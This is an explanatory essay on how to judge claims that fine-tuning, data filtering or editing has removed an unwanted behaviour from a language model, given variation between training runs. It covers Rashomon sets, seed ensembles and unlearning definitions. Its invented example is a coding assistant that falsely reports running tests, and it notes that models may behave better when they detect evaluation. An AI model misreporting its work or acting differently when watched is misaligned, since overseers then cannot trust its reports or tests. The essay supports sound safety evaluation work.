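# What it means for a safety intervention to remove a behaviour when retrained models disagree

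## What a removal claim says, and why retrained models disagree

Language models often learn behaviour during training that their developers did not want, such as flattering users or cheating at programming tasks. Developers respond by training the model further on better examples, removing the offending material from the training data, or altering the model's internals directly. If a test then shows little of the behaviour, they often report that they removed it. This claim is stronger than it looks, because training the same model twice in the same way can produce two models that behave differently.

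In an invented example, a company's coding assistant sometimes says it ran a program's tests when it did not. It does this on 300 of 1,000 test prompts, or 30%. The company trains the assistant further on a few thousand examples of honest reporting, then tests it again on the same 1,000 prompts. This time it makes 10 false reports, or 1%. The company's engineers write that the extra training removed the behaviour.

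"The score fell from 30% to 1%" describes two measurements, but "removed" also implies a comparison with something nobody measured, such as how the assistant would act on other prompts, or how it would have acted had it never picked up the habit. Suppose the company trained the assistant again from the start, with the same data and settings but without the honesty examples. The score might be 4% or 45%, rather than the 30% most people would expect. It would then be unclear what the assistant would have been like otherwise, and therefore what the engineers removed.

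### How a language model is made, and where chance enters

A language model is a neural network, a series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of this process. Developers first collect, clean and filter data. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous amount of this data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones and penalised for bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and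 testing until they are satisfied with the results, and many continue to fine-tune the model after release.

A training recipe consists of the data, architecture, objective and settings. One execution of the recipe is a training run, and the weights saved from it are a checkpoint. The company in the example tested a checkpoint, and its customers will use a checkpoint.

Two training runs that follow the same recipe can differ from the start, because the software sets the initial weights at random, typically by drawing them from a bell curve centred on zero. It also shuffles the training examples and works through them in small batches. The order matters because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Some recipes also switch off random parts of the network during training or make random changes to the examples. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, because the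 model learns from answers it has sampled. All these random choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, and an engineer who fixes its starting number, called the seed, gets the same choices each time.

Variation from hardware is harder to control. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different total. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) explains that, for a family of image-recognition networks, two models with the same initial weights and the same batches would be identical without this effect. Engineers cannot seed it and can only switch it off, which slows training, according to Summers and Dinneen (2021) in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) separates algorithmic sources of chance, such as random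 initial weights and batch order, from those that come with the implementation. Even a tiny rounding difference near the start can grow, because training is highly sensitive to early disturbances, according to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023).

With language models, it also matters which training stage a developer repeats. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so the random initial weights were drawn only once, at the start of pretraining. If two engineers fine-tune the same base model with different seeds, the order of the fine-tuning examples and some rounding will differ, but their models will share all the random effects of pretraining. Varying those effects too would require a second pretraining run, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

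### What fine-tuning, filtering and editing change

Fine-tuning continues training an existing checkpoint, and may change all of the weights or only a small set that engineers add for the purpose. Both the "before" and "after" models exist, and the second is trained from the first.

Data filtering happens before the model is trained. The company might search its training data for conversations in which programmers claim to have tested code they never ran, delete them, and train a new assistant on the rest. It has no earlier version of this assistant to compare it with, only a different model from a different run, and the gap between the two reflects random variation between runs as well as any effect of the filter. The same pair of scores, 30% and 1%, is therefore weaker evidence for a filter than for fine-tuning. Something in the fine-tuning must have lowered the rate in that particular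 model, although training on unrelated material might have done so too. With filtering, the new model might have scored 1% even if the company had deleted nothing.

Editing means changing only selected parts of a trained model, usually those that seem to carry one fact or association. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, describe it as overwriting, in which the model gives a new answer but the influence of the old training data remains. They object to calling editing, refusal training and several other techniques "machine unlearning". In its original sense, the term covers only methods that aim to produce a model like one that never saw a specified part of the data, called the forget set.

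### Underspecification and multiplicity

Chance in training matters because the training data and the usual tests leave many behaviours open, so separate runs can produce models that behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training data, but set aside by the developers). They compare this to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in the equation favours 3 and 7 over 5 and 5.

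In the invented case, suppose that the tests actually ran and passed in nearly all the training examples. These examples are equally consistent with an assistant that reports what happened and one that reports whatever would complete the task. Both do well on the company's usual benchmarks, and they differ only when the tests are slow or broken and the assistant skips them. Which of the two a training run produces may depend on the random order of the training examples.

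D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with defects that the training data would cause in any model. If doctors draw ink around the skin lesions they suspect, a cancer classifier will score better on their photographs by relying on the ink, and every retrained copy will share the fault. Developers can find out which kind of problem they have by changing something arbitrary, such as the seed, and checking whether the behaviour changes while the ordinary score stays the same.

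A related idea is model multiplicity, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) define in *Model Multiplicity* as the existence of several equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or in how they reach them. They cite two credit-scoring models that agree on every applicant in the data, although one bases a decision on gender and the other on income and tax payments. They add that any two models with different decision processes will disagree on some possible input, whether or not the data contain it. Two versions of the coding assistant could therefore both score 1%, on the same prompts, and still behave differently on a request that no tester has thought of.

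*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) traces such differences to developers' choices, which can be intentional, conventional or arbitrary. The seed is its example of an arbitrary choice, because no one knows how a seed will affect the finished model until they train the model and examine it. The set of models that perform about as well as the best one is called the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting and equally plausible accounts of one event.

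Researchers often treat underspecification and multiplicity as nearly the same, but the difference matters for removal claims. A training recipe is underspecified when its data, architecture and settings do not determine the behaviour. Multiplicity is a property of a set of models, and here it means that some of the models that fit well enough make false reports and others do not. The set may well contain dishonest assistants that a given recipe never reaches, perhaps because its way of adjusting weights favours the honest ones. Retraining with that recipe would then never reveal the multiplicity. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, also note that work on multiplicity mostly examines whether models conflict on inputs like the training data, while underspecification concerns what they do on unfamiliar ones.

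Developers cannot expect to eliminate multiplicity by adding criteria for selecting a model. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites an information-theoretic argument that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data, and other work in which extra criteria failed to resolve it for large neural networks.

### Four claims behind one word

An engineer who writes "we removed the behaviour" could mean any of four things.

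| Claim | What it would mean for the coding assistant | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | This checkpoint no longer makes false reports on the test | One model, tested prompts |
| Disposition claim | This checkpoint has no tendency to make false reports | One model, including conditions nobody tested |
| Resemblance claim | This checkpoint behaves like one that never acquired the habit | One model and a reference for comparison |
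| Recipe claim | Training with the honesty examples reliably gives assistants without the habit | Every run the recipe could produce |

The company's before-and-after test supports the test claim, except that the model still made ten false reports. Ten in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 0.5% to 1.8% on prompts of that kind, far below 30%. Testing more prompts would narrow the range and is cheap. Another training run is expensive, which largely explains why so much evidence about alignment comes from single checkpoints. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of a training stage that precedes fine-tuning, gives this reason for taking most of its results from one model. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method for safe and helpful answers, keeps the trained component fixed and samples its answers five times per prompt, because retraining every model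 from several seeds was beyond the budget. It cautions that resampling does not substitute for retraining. Repeated sampling shows how much one model's answers vary, but not how much a retrained model would differ.

### Removal and suppression

A disposition is a tendency that an object can have without ever showing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a fragile glass, which is disposed to break when struck. Wrapping the glass in packing material stops it from breaking but leaves it just as fragile; philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, mentions glassblowers who instead anneal a new joint, treating it with heat to make the joint itself less fragile. A light tap with a hammer may not distinguish the packed glass from the annealed one.

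An intervention suppresses a behaviour, rather than removing it, if it stops the behaviour on the tested inputs but the model can still show it on other inputs or after slight further training. The coding assistant might report honestly when a user asks about the tests, but go back to false reports at the end of a six-hour job or in Portuguese. It might also behave well because the prompts look like an evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use.

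The analogy is imperfect because packing sits outside the glass, as a filter that blocks a model's bad outputs sits outside the model, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be internal to the thing that has the disposition. Some also deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed only to break when struck without its packing. This objection suggests a useful rule for language models, that a claim about a disposition should name its conditions. For example, "no tendency to make false reports in short English conversations" can be true of a model while "no tendency to make false reports after another week of fine-tuning" is false.

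He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, build part of this into their evaluation. They measure how far the behaviour drops immediately, whether it returns after more training, and whether the model keeps its general abilities. To test durability, they retrain the model both on the data that originally induced the behaviour and on harmless reasoning examples. The harmless examples matter because if they bring the behaviour back, ordinary updates after release could too. Relapse under the original data is harder to interpret, since a model that never had the behaviour could also learn it from those data. Suppression would be the likelier explanation if the behaviour returned faster than such a model learned it, but a developer needs that second model to make the comparison.

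Writers on unlearning define removal differently. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "removal" only for eliminating the influence of particular training data, most simply by training a new model without it. They count further training and editing aimed at a model's outputs as suppression, however well these work. Their definition depends on how a model was trained, whereas the contrast between annealing and packing concerns what a model would do. A company can therefore succeed in one sense and fail in the other. In their example, an image generator trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw a recognisable Spiderman from what it learned from other data.

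### Resembling a model that never learned the behaviour

The resemblance claim comes from privacy law. A person who demands that a company delete their data wants, in effect, the model that would have existed without those data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains why there is no single such model. Retraining with different seeds gives different weights, so the proper reference is a distribution of retrained models.

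That reference may also show the unwanted behaviour. If the company deletes 2,000 dishonest conversations and retrains, the new assistants may still make false reports 8% of the time because they learned the habit from similar material that stayed in the training data. The fine-tuned assistant, which makes false reports 1% of the time, would then be more honest than the reference and would not resemble it. Yoon and colleagues similarly point out that a lower score on a test of forgotten knowledge is not always better, since a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a model that refuses every question scores close to zero.

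Triantafillou and colleagues would ask the company which reference it has in mind. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of the 2,000 listed conversations, and "unlearning" for undoing the effect of everything in the data that exemplifies the behaviour, including passages nobody has found. Deciding what belongs in the larger set takes judgment. For instance, it is unclear whether to include a novel in which an engineer lies about a safety check.

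Inspecting a model's weights does not settle whether it has unlearned. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a checkpoint could have come from training with or without the disputed data. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the procedure that produced the model. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), even full retraining cannot demonstrate unlearning to an outside observer unless developers design the process to leave evidence. A company may therefore know from its own records that it retrained without the conversations but be unable to prove it with the checkpoint alone.

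### Reliability of the recipe

The company will probably want to use its honesty examples on next year's assistant, and other companies may copy them. Both plans depend on the recipe claim, for which the company has only one observation. If the recipe failed in half of all runs, about half of the companies that tried it once would still see a success. Suppose a run counts as clean when the false-report rate ends below 2%. At 95% confidence, one clean run is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, and ten clean runs in a row with any rate up to about 26%. Testing a checkpoint on more prompts doesn't change these figures, because it adds no new runs.

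The starting point varies as well. The honesty examples brought one assistant down from 30%. Another run of the original recipe might produce an assistant that starts at 45% and has the habit in a form that the same examples barely reduce, or one that starts at 4% and has little to remove.

A checkpoint can also be better or worse than its recipe. An unreliable recipe sometimes produces an assistant that lacks the disposition, and the company could have good reason to release that assistant while knowing very little about the recipe. If a recipe works in nineteen runs out of twenty and the company ships the checkpoint from the failed run, its customers get an assistant that still has the disposition.

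## Three definitions of removal compared

Suppose the company tests whether its honesty examples work in general. It trains ten assistants with the original recipe, changing only the seed, and gives each the same 1,000 prompts. Five make false reports on 30% of the prompts and five on 1%. The company then fine-tunes all ten on the honesty examples. Of the five assistants with the 30% rate, four drop to 1% and one stays at 30%. The other five stay at 1%. The company then trains ten new assistants from scratch on data without the dishonest conversations. Two of these make false reports on 30% of the prompts and eight on 1%.

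| | Original recipe | After fine-tuning | Retrained without the bad data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at 30% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Runs at 1% | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Worst run | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 3.9% | 6.8% |

Whether the fine-tuning removed the habit depends on what the company compares. The worst run is as bad as before, but the mean false-report rate fell by 11.6 points. The fine-tuned assistants also resemble the retrained ones, with one bad run in ten instead of two. Researchers have developed formal tools for all three comparisons, mostly while studying fairness and privacy.

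### The worst case over all good models

The strictest definition covers every model that performs well, whether or not anyone has ever trained it. It rests on the Rashomon set. Let F be the model class, which for the coding assistant means every possible setting of its weights. Let L(f) be the loss of a model f, a number that measures its errors on held-out data, and let L₀ be the lowest loss of any model in F. For a tolerance ε, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set in effect as

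G(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L₀ + ε }

It contains every model whose loss is at most ε above the best. Now let b(f) be the rate at which model f shows the unwanted behaviour, and let t be the highest rate the developer will accept. The behaviour is gone, on this definition, if

b(f) ≤ t for every f in G(ε)

Under this definition, an intervention removes a behaviour if no model that performs about as well as the best one shows it more than a fraction t of the time. If t is 2%, the company's fine-tuning fails, assuming that the assistant that shows the behaviour 30% of the time otherwise programs as well as the rest. Testing can't prove removal, however many models pass, because a single comparably good model above t would refute it.

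Worst-case removal also calls for a different kind of intervention. Fine-tuning changes the weights of one checkpoint, but G(ε) depends only on the model class and the loss, so the set stays the same. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion about good models that make conflicting predictions. Once a developer has found the most accurate model, the only way to avoid the conflict is to change the dataset, the model class or the constraints. The company would have to count false reports in the loss, for example by adding honesty prompts to the held-out data. Assistants that make false reports would then have a higher loss and, with a small enough ε, fall outside the set.

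### How much good models can disagree

Marx and colleagues also measured how far good models can differ. They worked with classifiers that sort cases into two groups, such as people likely and unlikely to commit another crime. Take a baseline classifier h₀ and n cases, x₁ to xₙ. Let D(h, xᵢ) be 1 if another good model h disagrees with the baseline on case xᵢ, and 0 if it agrees. Then

ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₕ D(h, xᵢ)

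discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) × Σᵢ D(h, xᵢ)

where Σᵢ adds up over the cases and maxₕ takes the largest value over all models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one good model disagrees with the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single good model does.

The smallest example in "Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present, and each of the four combinations occurs 25 times. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff, can get at most three of the four combinations right. Four different classifiers do so, each failing on a different combination, and all score 75%. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100%, because the answer to every case depends on which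 classifier the developer picks. The same effect appears in a well-known dataset for predicting reoffending, where a classifier only 1% less accurate than the best gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

Accuracy limits this disagreement. When only two answers are possible, two models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong. The disagreements therefore cannot outnumber the two models' combined errors, so discrepancy is at most twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. The four classifiers reach this limit, since twice 25% is 50%. But the limit applies only to answers that affect the loss. If the held-out data includes no check on whether an assistant ran its tests, any share of its reports could be false without affecting its loss.

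The same measures can describe the habit itself. Suppose the company takes a clean assistant as the baseline and compares it with the five bad ones from the original recipe. If all five make false reports on the same 300 prompts, ambiguity is about 30%. If each does so on a different set of 300, ambiguity could reach 100% while discrepancy stays near 30%. The second pattern would suggest that the runs had learned different habits, which one set of honesty examples might not cover. Because language models sample their answers, each prompt has a probability of producing a false report. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures to probabilities by counting a case only if the estimate shifts by at least a chosen amount.

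### Tolerance, model class and search

A worst-case claim is hard to interpret unless it states its tolerance, ε. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. A larger tolerance can only add models, so the worst rate in the set can rise with ε but not fall. If the assistant that stayed at 30% also scores 2 points below the best on ordinary programming tasks, the fine-tuning may pass at a tolerance of 1 point but will fail at 3, even though the assistants are the same. Marx and colleagues advise making ε large enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in real use. They also compute their measures for every ε to show how much the choice matters.

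Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, used a statistical test to set the tolerance. In their main experiments they trained 1,000 medical-imaging models, in groups of 50, and counted a model as good unless its error rate differed significantly from that of the best model in its group. Accuracy varied by up to 16% within a group, yet only two models failed the test. This avoids an arbitrary tolerance, but it makes the result depend on the number of test cases. A company with a small test set will get a large Rashomon set because it has too little data to tell good models from mediocre ones.

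Membership in the set can depend on more than loss. Ganesh and colleagues define the set by any list of metrics, each with its own tolerance, so a developer could require similar programming scores and similar refusal rates. The metrics need to be chosen carefully, because including the false-report test excludes models that do badly on it and makes the removal claim nearly true by definition on those prompts. The same happens when the company adds honesty prompts to the loss. In both cases, it remains uncertain how the remaining models behave on other prompts.

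The model class raises a harder problem because it includes models that no ordinary training run would produce. An engineer could deliberately train a clean assistant to make false reports whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase. The assistant's loss would barely change, so it would belong to the Rashomon set, but it would fail any behaviour test that included the phrase. For large networks, worst-case removal is therefore probably unachievable for any behaviour that the loss does not measure. It is a sensible standard for a developer who fears that someone will tamper with the weights, but too strict for one who wants to know what their own training recipe will produce.

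No one can list the whole set of good models for a large neural network, either. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes exact listing for simple classes such as sparse decision trees, which reach a prediction through a few yes-or-no questions. The alternatives, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), are to sample models from the set or to search it for one with a particular property. Search suits a worst-case claim, since a single model can decide it. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues used a solver to look for the good model that agrees least with the baseline. The solver can certify that no good model disagrees more, or at least put an upper limit on the disagreement. Without such a certificate, failing to find a bad assistant may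 only mean that the search was poor.

Worst-case figures can also overstate how much models disagree. Singh and Castillo studied a risk-assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built new models from about 17,500 releases and found that similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners substantially more often than the theoretical minimum. But these were simple scoring systems, and the study compared them on the same predictions that their training loss measured. Language models may vary more in behaviour that their training loss doesn't measure.

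### From the full set to a sample of training runs

Developers can approximate the Rashomon set by retraining the model. Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning*: a developer trains a model from scratch with new random initial weights, discards it if its performance falls outside the tolerance, and repeats this until m models remain. These models are called an empirical Rashomon set. Faster methods exist, such as randomly removing parts of a trained network. But in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) consider retraining, with different initial weights, settings or variations of the data, the only approach that works for every model class and dataset. They find that a simple version that takes little compute can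 be enough to identify people about whom good models disagree.

Many companies already have such a set. Hsu and colleagues point out that trying out settings and seeds produces many near-optimal models as by-products. They argue that regulators and auditors should examine this set, not just the released model.

The company can use the same ten fine-tuned assistants to test for worst-case removal or for removal under repeated training. For the worst case, it treats them as an empirical Rashomon set, a small part of G(ε), and looks for the worst one. For repeated training, it treats them as a seed ensemble, a sample of what the recipe produces, and counts how often they misbehave. If the assistant at 30% also wrote bad code, the empirical Rashomon set would exclude it for performing poorly and the fine-tuning would pass, but the seed ensemble would keep it because the recipe produced it.

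Sampling also changes the loss a model needs to qualify. Nobody knows L₀, the lowest loss in the whole class, so Apicella and colleagues measure the tolerance from the best model in the pool they trained. A small pool may lack a very good model, which makes it easier for the others to qualify. Their estimates of the share of models within the tolerance typically differed from the full-pool figure by 14 percentage points when they used only ten models, and by about 3 when they used 50.

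Apicella and colleagues then tested which sources of randomness in training matter. They trained pools of 100 small networks on five datasets. Some pools varied only the initial weights, some only the order of the examples, some only dropout (which parts of the network are switched off), and some all three. On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally left the fewest models within the tolerance, because accuracy varied most, but those models disagreed most about individual cases. Varying the order or the dropout left more models within the tolerance, and these behaved more alike. Pools that varied everything looked much like pools that varied only the initial weights. On images, the source of randomness made less difference, but models could still disagree widely, with ambiguity reaching about 50% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images.

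Finding many good models is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently, and finding few is no evidence that they behave alike. Repeating only the post-training keeps the initial weights fixed, so it could understate the disagreement, but the disagreement can still be large. Lockfisch and colleagues started from pretrained networks and varied only the initial weights of the last layer. The resulting models disagreed on 1.2% of blood-cell images with one architecture and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

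Membership in the Rashomon set does not depend on how often training produces a model. One that would appear once in a million runs belongs just as much as one that appears every other time. The Rashomon ratio, which *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines as the volume of the good models divided by the volume of the whole class, does not give these frequencies either, because training does not pick weights evenly by volume. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, account for frequency by treating training as a random draw. Once a developer discards the runs outside the tolerance, the remaining models are a sample from a probability distribution over the Rashomon set.

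Their score for an input is high if the models' average prediction is far from 50% and each model's prediction changes little when the input changes slightly. They prove that an input that scores high under the average of the whole set will probably also score high under a sample of models, and that the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. This held in experiments with fine-tuned language models, even for small samples.

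The theorem is about averages, however, and assumes that every good model's prediction lies within a fixed distance of the average. The guarantee weakens as that distance grows. If one assistant in ten is bad, and on some prompt the bad ones always make a false report while the clean ones never do, the average probability of a false report is 10%, and each bad assistant is 90 percentage points away from it. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the situation that worries the company most, where a rare run behaves very differently from the others.

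### Means and shares across training runs

The ensemble definition is about what the recipe usually produces. Let f₁ to fₙ be n models from separate runs. A developer can summarise their behaviour in either of two ways:

mean rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ b(fᵢ)

share of affected runs = (number of runs with b(fᵢ) > t) / n

On this definition, the intervention works if the chosen summary is lower in the treated runs than in the original ones. In the company's case both summaries fall, the mean from 15.5% to 3.9% and the share of affected runs from 50% to 10%. This shows only a reduction. To claim removal, the company would also have to set a level at which the behaviour counts as gone. If that level were one affected run in a hundred, its fine-tuned assistants would not meet it.

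Two sets of honesty examples can produce the same mean but different shares of runs above the threshold. For example, another set might lower all five bad assistants from 30% to 6.8% and leave the clean ones at 1%. The mean would again be 3.9%, but half of the runs would still be above the 2% threshold. A developer who cares about the total number of false reports across many deployments might see no difference between the two sets. A developer who plans to train and release a single assistant would have a 50% chance of an affected run with this set and a 10% chance with the earlier one.

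A mean can also be far from the rate of every model it averages. None of the company's original assistants makes false reports at a rate near 15.5%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this pattern for skills that only some training runs acquire. Across seeds, the successful runs form one cluster and the failing runs another. A single run, or the mean of a few, is likely to land near the more common cluster. As networks grow and success becomes more common than failure, a typical run therefore seems to improve suddenly, although the mean over many runs rises gradually. The paper separates the probability that a run succeeds from how well successful runs perform. For the coding assistant, this would mean reporting how often the habit survives and how strong it is when it does.

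According to *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023), most papers that examine training randomness report a single summary statistic, such as the mean, the standard deviation or the number of failed runs, and only some look at the full distribution.

Singh and Castillo use a measure called self-consistency, the probability that two randomly drawn models agree on a given case. In the earlier example of a prompt on which only the bad assistants make a false report, two original assistants, drawn with replacement, would agree 50% of the time, two fine-tuned ones 82% and two retrained ones 68%. Self-consistency reflects chance variation between runs, but it doesn't measure honesty, since ten assistants that all made false reports on the prompt would agree every time. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 models misclassified, an error that comparing the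 models cannot reveal.

One training run is not enough to show how much an intervention changes a behaviour. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) used three seeds to repeat an alignment step meant to change the style of a language model's answers. Stereotyped answers increased in all three runs, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The largest and smallest increases differ by 0.67 points, which is more than the smallest increase itself. Because the size of the effect varied, the paper reports a range. It adds that three runs are too few for a stable estimate of how much training runs vary.

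An ensemble's result also depends on which random choices the developer varied. The company trained ten assistants from scratch before fine-tuning them. Suppose it had instead taken one original assistant and repeated only the fine-tuning ten times. If it had picked the assistant on which fine-tuning failed, all ten repetitions might have stayed at 30%, and if it had picked any other, all ten might have ended at 1%. In both cases the ten results would agree, and the company would not learn that the fine-tuning fails on one assistant in ten.

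Small ensembles can miss rare failures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 512 agents to reach a white line in a simple maze, changing only the seed. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, in 11 combinations. One of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If the true rate is one in 512, ten runs will miss this failure 98% of the time and a hundred runs will miss it 82% of the time. The rarer the failure a developer must rule out, the more runs it needs. These were small agents in a toy environment, and nobody has trained a frontier language model 512 times to look for a similar failure.

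### Matching retrained models

The distributional definition compares treated models with models that were never trained on the data in question. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact version, in which a method unlearns a person's data if training on the data and then applying the method produces the same distribution of models as never training on the data. A difference between one treated model and one retrained model therefore doesn't prove that the method failed.

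Identical distributions are hard to achieve without retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues state a looser version that other researchers adapted from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what one person's data can reveal. It requires both of these inequalities:

Pr( A(D − S) in C ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( U(A(D), S, D) in C ) + δ

Pr( U(A(D), S, D) in C ) ≤ e^ε × Pr( A(D − S) in C ) + δ

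D is the full training data, S is the forget set, and D − S is the data that remains. A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the original model and A(D − S) is a retrained one. U is the unlearning method, which takes the original model, the forget set and the training data and returns a treated model. C is any collection of possible models, Pr is a probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and e is about 2.718. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, while δ allows a small additional difference. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical. This ε is unrelated to the loss tolerance of the Rashomon set.

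The inequalities must hold for every collection C, which can represent any property a model might have. Treated models must therefore not have any property much more or much less often than retrained ones. Let C be the assistants that make false reports on 30% of prompts. If the ten runs represent the recipes accurately, the probability of being in C is 0.1 for a fine-tuned assistant and 0.2 for a retrained one. For this C, the inequalities hold with ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. If δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 2, so ε must be at least about 0.69.

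When ε is zero, the smallest δ that works is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any collection of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The original assistants are 0.3 away from the retrained ones, and fine-tuning reduces this to 0.1. The remaining 0.1 is a difference of one run in ten, which chance could easily produce.

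These figures cover only false-report rates, whereas the definition compares the models' complete weights. If the weights have nearly the same distribution, so does every behaviour that follows from them. The reverse does not hold, because two groups of assistants with the same false-report rates might differ in how often they flatter users. Ten runs give ten points in a space with billions of dimensions, which is too few to check the definition directly, so researchers have to estimate closeness from a few measurements.

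A good match to the reference can still leave the company with dishonest assistants, because the reference may itself have the habit, as two of the ten retrained assistants do. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the examples in the forget set had almost no influence of their own, so the retrained models are like the original ones. Under this definition, the right response is then to leave the model unchanged. Half of the company's assistants could go on making false reports and still fully satisfy the definition.

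The definition also heavily penalises assistants that are more honest than the reference. If fine-tuning had brought all ten down to 1%, the probability of a bad assistant would be 0 after fine-tuning and 0.2 after retraining. The first inequality would become 0.2 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, so δ would have to be at least 0.2 whatever the value of ε. By this measure, ten clean assistants are further from success than nine clean ones and one bad one. The measure suits a promise to delete someone's data, but it makes little sense if the aim is to stop false reports.

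The definition can still support a claim about honesty if the company also measures the reference. Let q be the probability that a retrained assistant is bad. According to the second inequality, the probability that a treated assistant is bad is at most e^ε × q + δ. With q = 0.2, ε = 0 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 30%, which is weak assurance. If the retrained assistants were never bad, the limit would be δ alone, or 10%. The value of q depends largely on which data was left out of retraining.

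## Theory of the model that never saw the data

"The assistant that never saw the dishonest conversations" could describe several models. Its training might have left out only the 2,000 conversations that the company found, or every passage in the data that shows the habit. It might come from a new training run, or from a replay of the original run with those conversations blanked out. The same fine-tuned assistant can match one of these reference models and differ greatly from another.

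### Which data the reference leaves out

Untraining and unlearning, as Triantafillou and colleagues use the words, differ in what the reference omits. With D for the full training data, S for the forget set, A for the training algorithm and S_full for every example of the behaviour in D, listed or not, the references are

untraining: A(D − S)

unlearning: A(D − S_full)

In their illustration, a model has learned to classify a dataset of shapes perfectly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. A model trained without these three gets the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the others in the dataset, but gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. Successful untraining gives exactly this result. Unlearning "being a circle or a star" instead means matching a model that never saw any circle or star, and in the illustration that model gets all of them wrong.

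How much untraining changes a model depends on how far its behaviour rests on the listed examples alone. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score that Feldman introduced in 2020. For a training example x with label y, it is

mem(x) = Pr( f(x) = y when x is in the data ) − Pr( f(x) = y when x is not )

where f is the trained model and the probabilities cover the random choices in training. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores close to 1, since no model would give that answer without having seen it. An ordinary circle scores close to 0.

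Dishonest conversations probably resemble the circles. If 2,000 similar conversations together cause a dishonest habit, each may still score near zero, because the model would learn the same habit from the other 1,999. Retraining without 200 of them could leave the habit at full strength, in which case perfectly untraining those 200 would too. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which untraining methods failed catastrophically when the forget set held only some of the corrupted examples.

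Unlearning avoids this problem, but someone must specify what S_full contains, and a partial forget set does not determine that. If the company lists 200 conversations in which programmers lie about tests, the behaviour they exemplify could be lying about tests, lying about finished work, or lying in general. Each broader reading gives a larger S_full and a different reference. Researchers working on language models often have no access to the pretraining data, and their forget sets may not be part of it.

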